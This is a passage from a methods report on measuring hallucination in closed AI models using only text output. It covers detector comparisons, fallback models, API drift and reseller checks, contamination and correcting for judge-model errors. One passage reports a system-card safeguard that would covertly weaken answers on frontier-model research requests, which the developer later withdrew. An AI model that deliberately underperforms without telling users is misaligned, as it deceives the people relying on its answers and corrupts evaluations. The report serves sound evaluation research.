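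Zhao and colleagues suggest that a surrogate can do well on code because judging a program is easier than writing one. This advantage is smaller for facts, because a model can't check a stranger's birthday by reasoning. The code result is therefore weak evidence that surrogates can catch invented facts.

An outsider can also read the surrogate's activations, which is more promising. Tan and colleagues trained probes to find self-consistent errors in answers from Qwen2.5 7B. A probe on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on the activations of other models reading the same answers scored 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.813 with Llama 3.2 3B. For this model, the probes therefore worked about as well or better without access to its own activations. The Llama 3.2 3B result is more relevant to closed flagships, because nobody testing one can choose a surrogate ten times its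 size.

### Keeping what several models agree on

Naser, whose audit found that models invented a large share of their references, also tested two ways to filter out the invented ones. The first counts how many of the ten models named the same title. Titles named by only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those named by two and 95.6% for those named by three or more. The second needs only one model and counts how often it gives the same reference in three attempts. References given once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those given at least twice.

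These figures may be too favorable, because Naser's totals suggest that they include papers the models picked from a supplied list. Those papers are presumably real, and several models would often pick the same ones. Including them would raise the success rate of both filters without testing whether agreement between models reveals which papers are invented.

Filtering by agreement also discards real references. About one in six titles that only one model named was real, and these may be the ones a specialist needs. The references that models get right are already heavily skewed toward famous papers, and requiring three votes would probably increase that bias.

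Agreement between models is much weaker evidence of correctness when answers are short. Two models are unlikely to invent the same twelve-word title by chance, but a package name may have only two or three words and follow a common pattern. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, so a rule that accepts anything three models agree on would accept all of them. Kim and colleagues found that models also often give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

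Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the larger Llama model got right. The questions in Tan and colleagues' study also had no answer options, which leaves many more ways to be wrong. A second model can therefore catch many of the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses, as long as it knows the answer.

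Naser also trained a classifier to recognize invented references from their text alone, using clues such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. When trained on references from nine models and tested on those from the tenth, it had an average AUROC of 0.834. The average was almost the same whether the tenth model was closed (0.839) or open-weight (0.828), which suggests that this kind of tool transfers between the two. Scores for individual models varied more, from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

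The labels in that test weaken the result. A real paper listed with only one of its authors could fail Naser's database lookup, so the classifier may have learned to recognize incomplete references as well as invented ones.

### What lack of access costs

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers from four open-weight models, which gives an estimate of how much worse detection is for outsiders who see only a model's text. Three detectors use only text, five also use token probabilities, and eight use internal activity. The 17 datasets include factual questions, summaries, math, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs, some calculated from the published results for each type of task.

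| Model | Text only, average | Token probabilities, average | Internals, average | Text only, best | Token probabilities, best | Internals, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.627 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

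On average, detectors with access to a model's internals beat text-only detectors by at most about 0.04, and for the smallest model they do no better. But these averages include several weak methods that use internal activity, and anyone with full access would choose a good one. The best detector with access beats the best text-only detector by 0.06 to 0.07 on the Llama models and by 0.13 on the Qwen models.

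Part of that advantage comes from training data. SAPLMA, one of the best detectors, learns from labeled right and wrong answers to the same kind of question as the test, while the text-only methods in the comparison need no labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar trained detector did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where it fell behind semantic entropy. The advantage of 0.06 to 0.13 is therefore closer to an upper estimate for someone who has labeled examples than to a measure of the general disadvantage of having only the text.

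The loss from using text alone also depends on the task. For tool use by Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector with access to more than the text scored 0.93, and the best text-only detector scored 0.79. On multilingual reading questions, the best text-only detector scored slightly higher, 0.74 against 0.73. Comparing repeated answers generally worked better than asking the model for a confidence score. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that compare answers scored 0.68 to 0.69, while stated confidence scored 0.58.

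Semantic entropy did much worse in tests by Li, Fang and colleagues than in the original study, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. They sampled five answers instead of ten, used newer models, and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a supplied text. A detector's published score is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work on other models and tasks.

Where an API provides token probabilities, they recover some of what is lost when only the text is available. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested a detector that uses these probabilities on GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1. Its median AUROC was 0.669 on these closed models and 0.642 on open-weight models, and it needed only one API call per answer. This is direct evidence that a detection method can work about as well on closed models as on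 open-weight ones, although the closed models tested are no longer current.

Even with the better detectors, a reviewer has a lot to check. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Those rates are roughly consistent with an AUROC slightly above 0.7. The detector flags 30 wrong answers and about 238 right ones, so only 11% of the flagged answers are wrong, and it misses 20 errors.

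*OpenHalDet* includes no closed models, and the models in the table have at most 14 billion parameters. The loss could be larger for a closed flagship that repeats its errors word for word, because text-only detectors depend heavily on variation between a model's answers. It could be smaller if the flagship's stated confidence is much more reliable than a small model's. Only the developer could measure the loss, by running both kinds of detector on the same answers.

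## Designing an evaluation that holds up without internal access

Detectors help a user decide which answers to check. Measuring how often a closed model errs is a different task because the result must describe a known product on relevant questions, with a known margin of error. An outsider can do this using only the model's text output, but a mistake at any stage can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models.

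### Fix what the test measures

A tester should first record the model's exact identifier. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, identifiers for models before the 4.6 generation end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that moves to the newest dated version, so recording only the alias doesn't establish which version answered. From the 4.6 generation on, identifiers such as claude-sonnet-4-6 have no date, but each refers to a single fixed snapshot, so the undated identifier is enough.

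Hidden instructions can change the error rate even when the snapshot stays the same. Willison (2026) quotes a notice to Claude about the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which happened after the model's training data ended. The notice lets Claude correctly answer a question about the suspension, when the same weights could otherwise only guess or abstain. Testers should therefore treat the app and the API as different products and test the one their intended users have.

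The search and reasoning effort settings also need to be fixed, since both changed error rates in the benchmark tests. A tester can't directly see how much reasoning an API performed, although *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit this from outside.

The hardest setting to control is fallback, in which a different model answers some of the questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Through the API, flagged prompts returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on fallback.

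Fable 5's API refused so many questions that the testing firm Vals AI turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8, as it explains in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). With the fallback, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

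If the two scores come from the same answers, the gap of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 then answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself, and at least 89% of those answers were right (55.56 ÷ 62.4). So the lower score is low mostly because of the classifiers, and the higher one measures the two models combined. Neither is a hallucination rate, because a refusal is not a false statement. With both models answering, no more than 7% of the questions got a wrong answer.

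An average over many subjects can hide a problem that is large in one of them. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, had help from other models on 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench test, and counting those tasks as failures lowered its score from 22.90% to 10.69%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

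Fallbacks also affect recall tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, so up to 9% of the answers reflect how readily Opus 4.8 guesses. Testers can identify these answers by saving the full log as well as the answer text, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. They can then report separately which questions the named model answered, which the fallback answered and which neither answered.

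Evaluators can't identify a safeguard from their logs if the developer conceals it. Fable 5's system card originally described a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model. Under the original policy, a tester asking technical questions about language models could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's own errors.

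### Check whether the model has changed

A product can change during a test while keeping the same name. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, and restored it on July 1 with new safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*). The restored product scored 54.8% on a software engineering test run by the company Mercor, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to a new classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on professional-services tasks hardly moved, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the change.

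A simple precaution is to ask the same control questions at the start and end of the test, and to alternate between the models being compared instead of testing one in March and the other in June. Where an API returns token probabilities, a much cheaper check is available. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. For each token that could come first in the reply, they averaged its log probability over one period and compared it with the average over the next:

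change = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

The averaging is necessary because the probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

The team found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. That is mildly reassuring for anyone testing OpenAI's models, but the study covered no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative for APIs that return only text. The method looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model visibly alters the answers, then monitors those prompts.

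Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Published weights stay fixed only for someone who runs a saved copy, and many researchers use a hosting company instead. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose open-weight models so that others could replicate the results, but queried them through hosted APIs. Some queries for one model went to a different provider, and two of the models ran at reduced numerical precision at least part of the time. Some queries for Qwen3-235B also went to the "Instruct-2507" version. Hung describes the weights as the same, but Alibaba released that version as an updated model. Changes to an open model or to how it is hosted can therefore also distort a comparison with a closed model.

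### Test whether an API serves the model it names

Resellers add another risk, because they can save money by substituting a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), the models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers to math and science questions than the official models did. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the wording of completions from 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with completions from Meta's published weights, and found that 11 endpoints differed.

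Newer tests cost less. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colors. Models have characteristic preferences even when told to choose at random. The tester collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official API once, then 50 per prompt from the suspect one, and compares the counts with a standard statistic:

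χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Suppose the official model picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, and the reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, the best estimate of how often it picks 7 would be 720/1,050, or 69%, so the reseller's model should have picked 7 about 34 times. The statistic is 19.9, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

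The five results then have to be combined. Miao and colleagues convert each prompt's *p*-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, as follows:

*T* = average of tan[π(½ − *p*)], combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

They first raise any *p* below 0.0001 to that value. If the number prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four each give an uninformative 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005. One prompt with a very low *p* is therefore enough to make the combined value low, which matters because two models may differ on only a few prompts.

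The test had high detection rates with 250 requests across 16 open and closed models. An audit cost less than five cents on the four models for which Miao and colleagues give costs. But different settings or a hidden instruction can also cause a failure, so a failed test doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. A dishonest reseller could also pass by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the real model.

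These tests also need a trusted reference. For a closed model, that reference is the developer's own API, so outsiders can't use the tests to check the developer. At best, they can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. For most studies, the simplest solution is to buy access directly from the developer.

### Choose questions the model has not practiced

A test underestimates a model's error rate if the model has trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for those questions. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the data can include what users typed, so a tester may leak a private question by asking it.

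The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Keeping data doesn't mean training on it, but the foundation could not take back a leaked question. Other testers can negotiate a no-retention agreement or retire each private question after using it. Comparing scores on published and unpublished questions, as Artificial Analysis does, gives a partial check.

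Writing new questions is safer, but they should cover old, obscure facts rather than recent events. The model has had a chance to learn such facts but has probably not seen the questions. If a model's training data end in August 2024, a question about 2025 tests whether it has search or admits ignorance, and is a poor measure of its recall. The training data also contain little about the last few months before the cutoff, because little had been written about them by then. Hung therefore relied mainly on statistics from 2010 to 2019.

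The mix of questions can matter even more than contamination. Suppose a model errs on 30% of questions about obscure facts and 2% of questions about common ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 16%. If only 5% of users' questions concern obscure facts, the rate they experience is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

Testers who have real questions from the intended users should sample from those. Otherwise, they should report the hallucination rate for each type of question, so that readers can weight the rates by the mix of questions they expect.

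Asking each question several times shows how consistent a model is, but repeated answers add less information about the error rate than answers to new questions would. If a model always repeats itself, asking 100 questions ten times each reveals no more about its error rate than asking them once.

### Correct for the judge's errors

Grading 1,000 answers by hand is expensive, so most testers use a judge model. The judge sometimes passes wrong answers and flags right ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. Testers should separate out abstentions first, so that the judge grades only attempted answers.

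Suppose the judge flags 12% of the answers, and hand-checking shows a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The flagged answers include some right ones and leave out some wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening:

true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

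This gives 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2%. The raw figure was almost 50% higher because most answers were right, and wrongly flagging even 5% of them adds more errors to the count than the judge misses.

The correction also widens the margin of error. With *f* for the flagged share and *n* for the number of answers, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For 1,000 answers this is about 2.4 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 5.9% and 10.6%. That assumes the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of hand-checked answers, which adds two terms to the variance:

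variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *r* is the corrected error rate, *a* is the sensitivity, *b* is the specificity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that people checked. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Answers graded by the judge | Right answers checked | Wrong answers checked | Margin |
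|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | judge's error rates known exactly | judge's error rates known exactly | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | ±4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 350 | 50 | ±3.5 points |

Checking more correct answers helps about as much as having the judge grade ten times as many answers. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest checking a small batch first, then deciding how to divide the remaining effort.

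At an error rate of 8.2%, however, a person has to check about 600 randomly chosen answers to find 50 wrong ones. Those 600 checks would give the error rate to within about 2.2 percentage points without a judge. The correction therefore saves work only if the tester can reuse the judge's measured error rates for other models.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to evaluate another is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two open-weight models on biology questions. Fiedler scored the judge on each model's answers by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

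The same could happen when comparing an open model with a closed one. Suppose a judge flags 12% of the answers from each. It catches 90% of the open model's errors but only 60% of the closed model's, perhaps because the closed model's errors are more fluent or because the judge would make the same mistakes. Correcting both results with the judge's accuracy on the open model gives each model an error rate of 8.2%. Correcting the closed model's result with the judge's accuracy on that model gives 12.7%.

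The safest approach is to hand-check answers from every model in the comparison. Prediction-powered inference starts from these human grades and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers to reduce the sampling error. In the example above, 600 checked answers plus 1,000 judged ones would narrow the margin to about 1.8 points. This method also performed better in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak or treated the models differently.

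### Decide what the result supports

Michaelov and colleagues sort claims about closed models by how much information each claim requires. Unannounced changes create what they call the versioning problem, and hidden components create the credit assignment problem. The third problem, information restriction, arises when a study needs probabilities or internal activity that the API withholds. The table applies their framework to hallucination.

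| Claim about a closed model | Is text output enough? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| It can invent a court case | Yes | Nothing |
| It errs on 8% of these questions | In principle | Versioning |
| It errs less often than another model | In principle | Versioning and credit assignment |
| A feature of its training makes it guess | In principle | All three |
| A particular internal circuit makes it guess | No | Weights are necessary |

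Michaelov and colleagues want developers to let users select an exact model version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give credible assurances about both. They say no developer does all of this. Anthropic's fixed snapshots meet part of the first condition, but according to its *Model Deprecations*, the company regularly retires older models, and nobody can rerun a test on them after that. The safety classifiers around a model may also change even when its weights are fixed.

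The credit assignment problem does not arise when a claim describes the whole product's behavior without trying to explain it. For example, an evaluator could soundly claim that "Fable 5 with its fallback answered 7% of these questions wrongly", but not that "Fable 5's training made it accurate". Publishing the test dates, settings and full logs helps others see which claim the evidence supports.

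### Whether audits need more than text

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Tests limited to these can miss failures that occur only on unusual inputs, and they reveal little about what causes a failure or how to fix it. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which prompt changes are most likely to cause a failure, examine internal activity, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper says auditors should also see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

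The argument for internal access is strong for rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous error on one question in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing it. The argument is much weaker for an average error rate, which depends only on what the product outputs. Access to the weights would not make a random sample of 1,000 answers more representative. Testing the weights alone could even mislead, because people use the model with its classifiers, search and hidden instructions.

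Developers object that sharing weights risks theft. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs white-box tests without releasing the weights, with legal agreements to protect secrets. Alternatively, an outsider could write the test and the developer could run it. For example, the outsider could supply 1,000 new questions, and the developer would use them to compare a text-only detector with a probe. The outsider would have to trust that the developer tested the deployed model and reported every result, but could partly check this by repeating the text-only part through the public API.

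Ordinary researchers get little help from the law in gaining access to closed models. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The powers are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, and they give universities and journalists no right of access. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, but not to open their models to outside testers.

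Government institutes have gained more access through agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test major models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested unreleased models with developers' cooperation. Both institutes concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their tests have produced little evidence about everyday factual errors.

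### A checklist for testing transfer

Suppose a study of open-weight models finds that they err more often on obscure facts, and a tester wants to know whether a closed model does the same. With 500 obscure and 500 common questions, and error rates of 20% and 10%, the gap would be 10 points with a margin of about 4.4, before allowing for the judge's errors. The same steps suit most findings about behavior:

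1. State which of the five kinds of transfer is being tested, and check that the available access is enough to test it.
2. Reproduce the finding on the original open-weight model, from a saved copy of the weights and using only text. If it disappears, the new test is at fault or the original result was fragile.
3. Add open-weight models of different sizes and with different post-training. An effect that weakens as models grow may be absent in a closed flagship.
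4. Give every model the same new questions, permission to abstain, search tool and, as far as possible, reasoning effort.
5. Record the identifiers, dates, refusals and fallbacks, and repeat the control questions at the end.
6. Hand-check some answers from each model, and correct for the judge separately for each.
7. Decide before the test how large a difference would count as a failure to transfer, and ask enough questions to detect it. A result too imprecise to show an effect is not evidence that the effect is absent.
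8. Repeat the test on a closed model from another developer, and again when the first developer releases a new version.
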